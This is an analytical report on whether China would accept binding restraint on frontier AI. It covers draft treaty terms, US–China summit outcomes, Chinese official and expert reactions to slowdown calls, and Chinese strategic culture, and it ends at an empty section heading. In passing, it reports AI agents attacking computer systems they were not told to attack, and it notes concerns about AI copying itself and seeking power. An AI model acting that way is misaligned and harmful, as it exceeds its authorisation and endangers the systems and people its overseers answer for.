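# Would China Accept Binding Restraint on Frontier AI Development?

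## What would China be asked to accept, and what would make it binding?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do most of that work. The leaders, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are American, and their closest followers are Chinese. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones.

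Some researchers want limits on frontier AI development because they fear that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work, would escape human control and could cause human extinction. Others worry more about engineered diseases, cyberattacks, mass unemployment or a war that starts because one state thinks its rival is about to pull ahead. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of AI agents, in an incident at OpenAI, had attacked computer systems that nobody had told it to attack. Governments have gone less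 far. The White House has advocated placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would add oversight without limiting development.

A limit that leaves China out would probably not last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think a US–China deal without global enforcement would also fail, because the next closest country would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. Politically, no government wants to hold back its own industry and let a rival take the lead. On 6 December 2026 Amodei wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's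 *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

### The ladder of commitments

Whether China would accept a limit depends on the proposal, because the proposals differ widely in what they require. They fall into five levels, each more demanding for a state than the one before.

1. Talks and incident notices. China's foreign ministry confirmed a government dialogue on AI in May 2026, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the two presidents added a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither step restrains anyone's research.

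2. Limits on use. In November 2026, by the US Treasury Secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out. A promise of this kind constrains armies and leaves the laboratories alone.

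3. Parallel domestic safety rules. Each country regulates its own developers for its own reasons and tells the other roughly what it is doing. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". China already has much of the machinery, since its regulators run a system of mandatory registration and testing of models. That system grew out of controls on online information and now extends to companion chatbots and, increasingly, to AI agents.

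4. Mutual limits on the pace or scale of training. The example here is Plan A, the course recommended in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan calls for a US–China "verified slowdown" with companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely", in the words that Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes.

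5. A verified halt. Both countries stop advancing the frontier and let others check that they have stopped. Plan A itself reaches this rung in 2035, when the two governments pause at the level of top human experts for five years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises the terms: each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

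Binding restraint on frontier AI development begins at the fourth rung. States could also write the lower commitments into treaties, but a treaty on incident hotlines or weapons would leave companies free to train whatever they liked. Domestic rules bind companies, but a government can rewrite them whenever it wants. Sheehan thinks mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now and would treat one as a bonus. Amodei's position falls between rungs. He wants to coordinate with China on the pace of development, but not to halt it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a stop both infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He would also keep the US export controls that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

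### The November 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed text for the top rung comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. They drafted fifteen treaty articles and a commentary on the precedents for each. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and offer the treaty as an end point that governments could approach in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels.

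The draft puts an Executive Council of the United States and China in charge. The council decides by consensus and can later admit others. A technical body runs the agreement day to day, and either country can veto its decisions. The central limits use a count of arithmetic operations (FLOP), the usual measure of how much computation goes into training a model.

| Activity | Size | What the draft provides |
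|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| New training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Cluster of AI chips | Above the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Declared, monitored facility only |

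These numbers are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, so China would be accepting a ceiling of a third of what DeepSeek has already used. Scher and colleagues chose the figure to leave a margin for error, because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at half their peak speed. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do minor work but could not practically train a prohibited model.

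Both countries would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on their territory and bring it into a declared facility. Inspectors would then follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, which would help China by reversing the logic of the present export controls. But each transfer of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the Executive Council, and so of Washington. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, a burden for China, which is still building up its own chip industry.

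The draft limits research because a cap on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run of about 4 × 10²² FLOP would match one of 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The draft therefore bans or supervises work that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, but leaves alone narrower research in fields such as medicine. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a follow-up on how to police the research limits, explains that companies could continue serving their existing models.

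The enforcement article would probably be the hardest for Beijing to accept, and perhaps for Washington too. A member with credible evidence that another state was building superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage that state's systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a measured strike as aggression.

One assumption in the 2025 draft may already be out of date. The draft concentrates on training and largely leaves the running of finished models alone, because when it was written, existing models did not seem able to do much to advance AI research on their own. It warns that once models could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control their use as well, by more invasive means. By September 2026, Amodei was describing AI's growing ability to build the next generation as the main driver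 of progress. An agreement negotiated now would likely have to require more of China than the 2025 draft did.

### What "binding" means

A summit statement is a political promise, and a government can abandon it without breaking any law. A treaty creates legal duties, but usually in steps. Signature signals that a state intends to join. Ratification is its formal consent to the obligations, which apply once the treaty enters into force, and some treaties never do. (A state that did not sign at the start can join later in a single step, accession, as China did with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.)

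A weaker duty applies between signature and ratification. Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If China signed a cap on training and then rushed through an enormous training run before ratifying, it would arguably breach that duty. The case for a breach would be much weaker if its companies carried on as before. Under the same article, China could end the duty by making clear that it did not intend to ratify.

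Even ratified treaties usually allow states to withdraw. The standard arms control clause lets a state leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the state itself judges whether they have. Treaties and proposals differ in the notice they require and the conditions they place on leaving. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The choice between four months and twelve matters a good deal because the follower is only seven months behind the leader.

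Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not completely rule out withdrawal. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot leave a treaty that is silent on withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 adds a narrow exception for a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an AI treaty could plausibly meet that test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A court would not necessarily settle a dispute over withdrawal. China acceded to the Vienna Convention in 1997 with a reservation to Article 66, which sends certain disputes about the validity and ending of treaties to judges, arbitrators or conciliators, and the United States has never ratified the Convention.

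Finke argues that unless the parties can physically switch off each other's chips, great powers would have only minor material reasons to keep even a "binding" AI treaty. The main remaining reason would be the damage to their reputation if they broke it.

### Who decides in China

The Communist Party leadership would decide whether China accepts a binding limit. A 2023 law on foreign relations places foreign policy under the Party's "centralized and unified leadership", and Xi Jinping heads both the Party and its commission on foreign affairs. The State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates and concludes treaties. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify important treaties, and the president then ratifies them in line with its decision. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires this step for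 several kinds of treaty, including political treaties and any that conflict with Chinese law. A treaty capping AI training would almost certainly need the Standing Committee's approval.

The Standing Committee does not act as an independent check on the leadership the way the US Senate can on a president. In 1999 the Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty against President Clinton's wishes. China signed the treaty in 1996 and has not ratified it either, but its delay reflects what the leadership wants. A Chinese signature without ratification is therefore best read as a deliberate position that Beijing can hold for decades.

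### Signing, complying and getting caught

Whether China would sign a limit, whether it would comply and whether others could tell are separate questions, and in past arms control the answers have sometimes differed. The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of it. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

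Compliance also depends on local governments, not just China's leaders. Beijing could sign in good faith, but a provincial government might still shield a favoured AI company from inspection, much as some local officials under-reported pollution in the 2010s to protect their factories.

China and the United States each have less reason to sign if they expect the other to cheat undetected. More checking would ease that fear, but it would also make joining more burdensome. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so entangled that a rival could verify a limit only by looking deep into a state's economic and military secrets. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a US–China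 pause in which both countries are better off if both comply, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause in the model, a country that cheats late reaches the frozen frontier faster than one that cheats early.

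## What has China said and agreed on limiting AI so far?

China has never agreed to limit AI development. By December 2026 it had agreed with the United States to hold talks, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials say it also made a promise about other major military operations. When American executives called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, two Chinese ministries attacked the idea within days. Yet Chinese leaders regularly say that AI must stay under human control, and at least one senior adviser would accept restrictions on certain kinds of system.

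### Agreements with the United States

Most of the record comes from five meetings since 2024. Everything the two governments agreed to at those meetings is on the two lowest rungs of the ladder.

| Meeting | Outcome | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First government talks on AI risks | 1 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | 2 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plan for a new government dialogue on AI | 1 |
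| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue set up, with a channel for AI incidents | 1 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action | 2 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Too vague to place |

These commitments come from separate national accounts of each meeting, not from signed documents, so it matters where the accounts differ.

The Chinese and American presidents agreed to open a government dialogue on AI at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, the diplomat who heads the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. Two specialists in technology policy, Tarun Chhabra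 of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side. Afterwards the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China emphasised its protest against American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides held no second round before President Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put the commitment in their summaries of the meeting, which makes it the best documented item in the table. Neither government gave up much by making it, since the United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022 and no nuclear power had announced a wish to let a machine decide on a launch. The Lima statement includes no way to verify compliance. It also leaves both armed forces free to use AI in early warning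 and intelligence, where an error could mislead the people who make the decision.

Official talks then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS), describes "constructive exchanges" on AI and an agreement to launch a dialogue. A second Fudan University commentary (2026) places the AI talks within the summit's larger aim, a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), uses nearly the same phrase. The AI dialogue is thus part of an effort to steady the whole relationship, and would probably suffer if a quarrel over Taiwan or trade undid that effort.

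Officials planned to hold the first AI talks of Trump's presidency shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit to work on the incident channel.

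After the summit, each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House list has the same substance, but it calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says that the two sides agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Because the Trump administration applies its term to AI in general, the dialogue's name does not show that Beijing agreed to discuss superintelligence in the researchers' sense. The mismatch also suggests that the two governments have barely begun to define their terms, and a treaty limit would require exact definitions. The incident channel is poorly defined too. Berkowitz notes that it is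 unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also promised to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter more for AI than it seems, since a military crisis is one of the situations where an AI failure would do the most harm.

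In public, Trump was more hostile to limits than Xi. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that ten days before the summit, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The newspaper took Xi's words as a sign of some openness to boundaries. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already called for AI to remain always under human control, so Xi's statement was not a new concession. And while Trump was ruling out controls, Xi could favour them in general terms without risking a request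 from Washington for a specific one.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is the hardest to assess, because the details of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI come from the American side. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then added that they had not gone into the definition. The same day, he said of strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology, "Frankly, I won't allow that." Xi's remarks in the same report concern trade and the stability of relations.

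Bessent gave two versions of the military promise on CNBC the next day. As AsiaOne quotes him, he first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched" without human involvement. The first version would require a human to take part even when a single drone chooses a target, while the second would let the drone act alone once a commander had ordered the operation. Without a Chinese text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he accepted either as Bessent worded it.

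It is doubtful that the dialogue promised for November ever met. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear in early December. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen either. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects they will need to settle tariff cuts and the trade truce.

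### China's record in international bodies

China has been much more active in multilateral AI diplomacy than in its talks with Washington, but it has mostly sought something other than limits. None of the texts described here requires a state to restrain a developer. In the 2023 initiative, which Xi announced at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, China supported testing AI systems according to their level of risk. It also insisted that every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral sanctions to hold others back. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In February 2025 it signed the statement of the Paris AI summit, which the United States and Britain refused to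 sign.

Since then Beijing has concentrated on access to AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and Xi pressed for a global AI body at that year's summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum (Stan, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*, 2026). At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). Xi opened the conference with a speech titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI ..." (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). The same month, China's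 ambassador to the UN in Geneva told the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance about his country's work on capacity building and the need to bridge AI divides.

In this diplomacy, fairness mainly means that poorer countries should get the technology too. That fits poorly with proposals such as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which puts the United States and China in charge. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). Xi wants the United Nations to lead the regulation of AI. Beijing could drop this position if a deal with Washington were attractive enough, and it already negotiates with Washington alone on other matters. But it would still have to explain to its partners why two countries should decide how much computing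 power everyone else may use.

China has had to respond to actual proposals for limits on military AI, and it has been selective. In April 2018 it told a UN meeting that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. According to its position paper, such weapons have five features: they are lethal, no human can intervene at any stage, nobody can switch them off, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, so the ban would have restricted China very little. In 2023 China abstained when the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons.

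With voluntary statements too, China seems readiest to agree when the wording is general or when the ban covers things it does not plan to do. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, both China and the United States endorsed a general call for the responsible military use of AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a more specific "blueprint for action", but China did not. The blueprint asked for human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower sentence that covered only the decision itself. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign. China has also not joined the American-led political declaration on military AI of 2023.

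### The reply to the September 2026 slowdown calls

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him within hours. Two Chinese ministries had responded by Monday.

In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should jointly promote AI's open and inclusive development. Forlini treats this as a rejection of the slowdown, which is a fair reading of the tone, but the wording is vaguer. Guo criticised the way Americans were talking about AI and did not say what China would do if another government offered it a mutual limit.

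The commerce ministry went further, describing the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI, according to Global Times coverage cited in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. The ministry's reaction is easier to understand given that the essay's requests to Washington included tighter export controls and a crackdown on chip smuggling, since responding to foreign export controls is part of the ministry's job.

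State media argued at greater length. The Global Times, a combative newspaper owned by the Party's main daily, ran several articles in a week quoting Chinese researchers and industry analysts, who mainly objected to the terms. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, said that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly seeking to widen the American lead. He had a point about the essay, because accepting Amodei's plan would have meant China agreeing to stay behind. Amodei had said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while preserving their lead over China, according to Reuters, as cited in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

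Chinese critics also complained that safety was a cover for business interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the companies whose executives had called for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down." Later events partly contradicted him. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Altman said OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". A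 sceptic in Beijing could answer that six weeks is a small fraction of the American lead.

Qi's article also presents both the executives who wanted to slow down and the politicians who opposed a moratorium as defenders of American hegemony. On that view, China has little reason to care which side wins the argument in Washington, and would be as suspicious of an American offer of restraint as of a refusal. That suspicion is more worrying for a future agreement than the complaints about Amodei's terms, because better terms would not remove it. But the view comes from analysts whom a nationalist newspaper chose to interview, and China's leadership has taken a different line by setting up a dialogue with the same American government.

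State media did not dispute that AI is dangerous. Chen's article cites the four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, and OpenAI's finding that one of its models had reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. It uses them to argue that even the winner of a race could not escape the risks. In the article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned that a winner-takes-all approach would leave the major powers without basic safeguards. He objected to governance that locks in an existing advantage, which does not rule out other kinds of limits.

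The September replies are good evidence that China would refuse a slowdown designed to keep it behind. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to an equal limit, because no American government had offered one and Trump opposed the idea.

### What Chinese officials fear, and what their rules restrict

The minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service, published an essay on AI the same weekend as Amodei. He listed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). His view matters because a minister in that post is a trusted Party official, and he was writing about his own area of responsibility. But the fear he describes differs from the one behind the American proposals. A government worried that AI will undermine its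 rule may conclude that it needs tighter control over what models output and who uses them, which it can impose without slowing research. The same fear might support restraint if China's leaders came to believe that they themselves could not control the next generation of models.

Xi also told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and he asked for systems of early warning and emergency response. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, has called for "guardrails and brakes". The image of brakes can support more than one policy. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang used it at Davos in January 2025 to present safety measures as what allows a country to go fast, saying that a driver without working brakes cannot press the accelerator with confidence.

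China's technical guidance comes closer to the concerns of researchers who worry about losing control of AI. A national standards committee under the internet regulator published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The framework considers the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The update gives more attention to loss of control over advanced systems, the risks of open-source models and the use of AI to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. However, the framework is only advice to developers, with no penalties and no limit on the size of a training run.

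China's binding domestic rules mostly apply when AI is released to the public, not while it is being developed. The main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. It exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory therefore needs approval before it releases a chatbot to the public, but under this regulation it can train a much larger model for internal use without approval. Chinese rules are stricter than American ones about public release, but they do not limit the development of better models. In May 2026, according to Kanchwala, Beijing confirmed that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. That law could extend regulation to development, and whether it does will be better evidence of the leadership's intentions than most speeches.

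### The Hong Kong forum and the debate among experts

The clearest Chinese answer so far to the calls for a slowdown came from a panel in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore organised the forum. The South China Morning Post reported the discussion the next day, and Kanchwala and Faisal both relay its account.

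Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, a large state-backed research institute, and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should work on making AI systems trustworthy rather than hold back progress over "one concern or another." But he argued that restrictions should apply to systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals without human direction.

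How much Gao would restrict depends on how broadly one reads the exception. A narrow reading covers only a machine that has already gone beyond what its makers intended, which no company wants to build. That reading would resemble China's 2018 position on autonomous weapons, which also referred to learning beyond human expectations. A broader reading could include AI systems that design and train their own successors, the development that worries Amodei most. The panel discussed such systems at length and agreed that the industry was already dealing with the issue.

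The moderator, Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, made a remark that counts against the narrow reading. He warned that a leading model might exceed its developers' limits before they saw it coming. If he is right, a rule that applies only to systems that have already exceeded their design would take effect too late. Regulators would have to act earlier, based on what a model might do, and that soon leads to limits on training in general. Neither report records whether Gao responded.

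Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to the people making the proposal. He said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with steady innovation. A new aircraft design cannot carry paying passengers until a regulator has certified it. Applying that rule to AI would be a demanding form of domestic regulation, on the third rung of the ladder. Gong also wanted compulsory incident reporting. For the US–China channel, he proposed that the two sides align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents each must report. The two governments could adopt this suggestion sooner than any other that Chinese participants made at the forum.

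None of these speakers can commit China to anything. Gao is worth listening to because advisers with committee seats like his help to frame the choices that leaders see, and "development is paramount" is close to what the leadership says elsewhere. But the leaders did not have to take responsibility for his remarks. Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance") (谢, 2026), quoted the university leaders who opened the event and Hong Kong's justice secretary, but did not mention the argument about slowing down.

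Other Chinese scientists go much further than Gao. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that humanity had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humans. In October 2025 Andrew Yao, China's most decorated computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, signed an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants such a ban, collected similar statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The collection shows that a Chinese scientist can hold these views in public without disgrace, but it is a poor guide to how common the views are because MIRI was looking for encouraging signs.

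Some of these experts have a channel to the government. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, brings together existing research bodies and well-connected figures such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders have credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear, and it does not appear set up to test frontier models itself. The association could prepare the technical side of an agreement, but it would not decide whether China signs.

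Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, joined Western laboratories in pledging not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below a set threshold. In December that year, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic set of commitments. More recently, however, a Chinese industry leader has called for faster development. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, the chairman of Huawei, said in September 2026 that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones report and should build faster. Huawei sells AI chips, so it gains from more training. But his explanation is plausible, and an Oxford researcher whom Stan cites accepts the premise. Developers some months behind may not have seen the behaviour that alarmed their American rivals. Until they do, much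 of the evidence for a limit will reach Beijing from companies that it accuses of wanting to hold China back.

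## Does Chinese strategic culture favour or resist negotiated limits?

Beijing distrusted American arms control proposals long before anyone suggested arms control for AI. Strategic culture is a state's lasting beliefs about conflict, adversaries and the use of force. Scholars disagree about where these beliefs come from and how much they guide decisions. Most of their debate is about war, so it bears only indirectly on whether China would sign a treaty. Chinese nuclear experts have written more directly about technology, secrecy and arms control, so their work is the better guide to how Beijing would receive a proposal to cap AI.

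### The military classics and the Ming record

Chinese leaders since Deng Xiaoping have said that China will never seek hegemony, and in its white papers the government attributes its defensive military policy partly to a tradition of valuing harmony. The best-known challenge to that account is *Cultural Realism* (1995), in which Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, asked whether China had a consistent strategic culture and whether it affected what rulers did.

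Johnston started with the Seven Military Classics, a collection from 1083 that includes Sunzi's *Art of War* and formed the basis of the imperial military examinations. He used cognitive mapping to break each text down into claims about cause and effect, such as which policies make a state secure. He also studied how the writers used key words and symbols. From this he worked out how each text ranked accommodation, defence and attack as ways of dealing with an enemy. Similar rankings across the texts would point to a single strategic culture. He then analysed Ming dynasty (1368–1644) memorials, the policy papers that officials sent to the throne, about how to handle the Mongols. He compared the officials' preferences with Ming policy.

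Johnston found two traditions in Chinese strategic culture. In the Confucian one, a ruler wins over enemies by governing well and fights only as a last resort. He named the other "parabellum", from the Latin maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. It assumes that conflict is constant, that one side's gain is the other's loss and that force works. Officials justified their decisions in Confucian language but followed the parabellum tradition in making them, favouring attack when strong and holding back when weak. Johnston also cited studies that found the People's Republic resorted to violence in 72 percent of its foreign policy crises, against 27 percent for the Soviet Union and 18 percent for the United States. Those figures are more than thirty years old, and China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

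Joseph Esherick's review of *Cultural Realism* finds a serious problem in how Johnston classified Ming strategies. Johnston counted "active defence" as an offensive strategy, although a footnote defines it as attacking Mongols who were raiding inside Ming territory. Almost any government would fight off raiders, so the count makes the Ming look more aggressive than they were. Esherick also objects that Johnston treated advice to hold back as only a reaction to weakness, without considering that political preferences may have kept the army weak. The second objection matters more for arms control, because a government that chooses to keep its forces small is already practising restraint.

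Even if Johnston is right, parabellum thinking does not rule out treaties. He concluded that strategic cultures may differ less between countries than his colleagues assumed, and American and Soviet leaders with a similar outlook still signed limits on their missiles.

In *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, a newer reading of the same texts, Stevens (2026) reaches a similar view of Chinese warfare. He argues that Western readers make too much of Sunzi's line about subduing the enemy without fighting, which is one ideal in a book mostly about how to fight cleverly. He describes China as defensive in strategy and offensive in tactics, preferring to deliver a heavy surprise blow, teach the enemy a lesson and withdraw. But he accepts that nobody can show, in the closed politics of the Xi era, that leaders draw on the classics when they make decisions. Leaders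 may also quote the classics selectively. For *Revising China's Strategic Culture*, Ghiselli (2018) examined more than two decades of articles in a People's Liberation Army (PLA) journal and found elements of ancient thought in modern military doctrine. He calls this use of ancient thought "cherry-picking" in his subtitle. Writers who defend the peaceful image can be just as selective. Hui writes in *Confucian Pacifism or Confucian Confusion* that presenting China through Confucian pacifism is like presenting Western history through Kant's essay on perpetual peace.

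### Defensive beliefs and offensive wars

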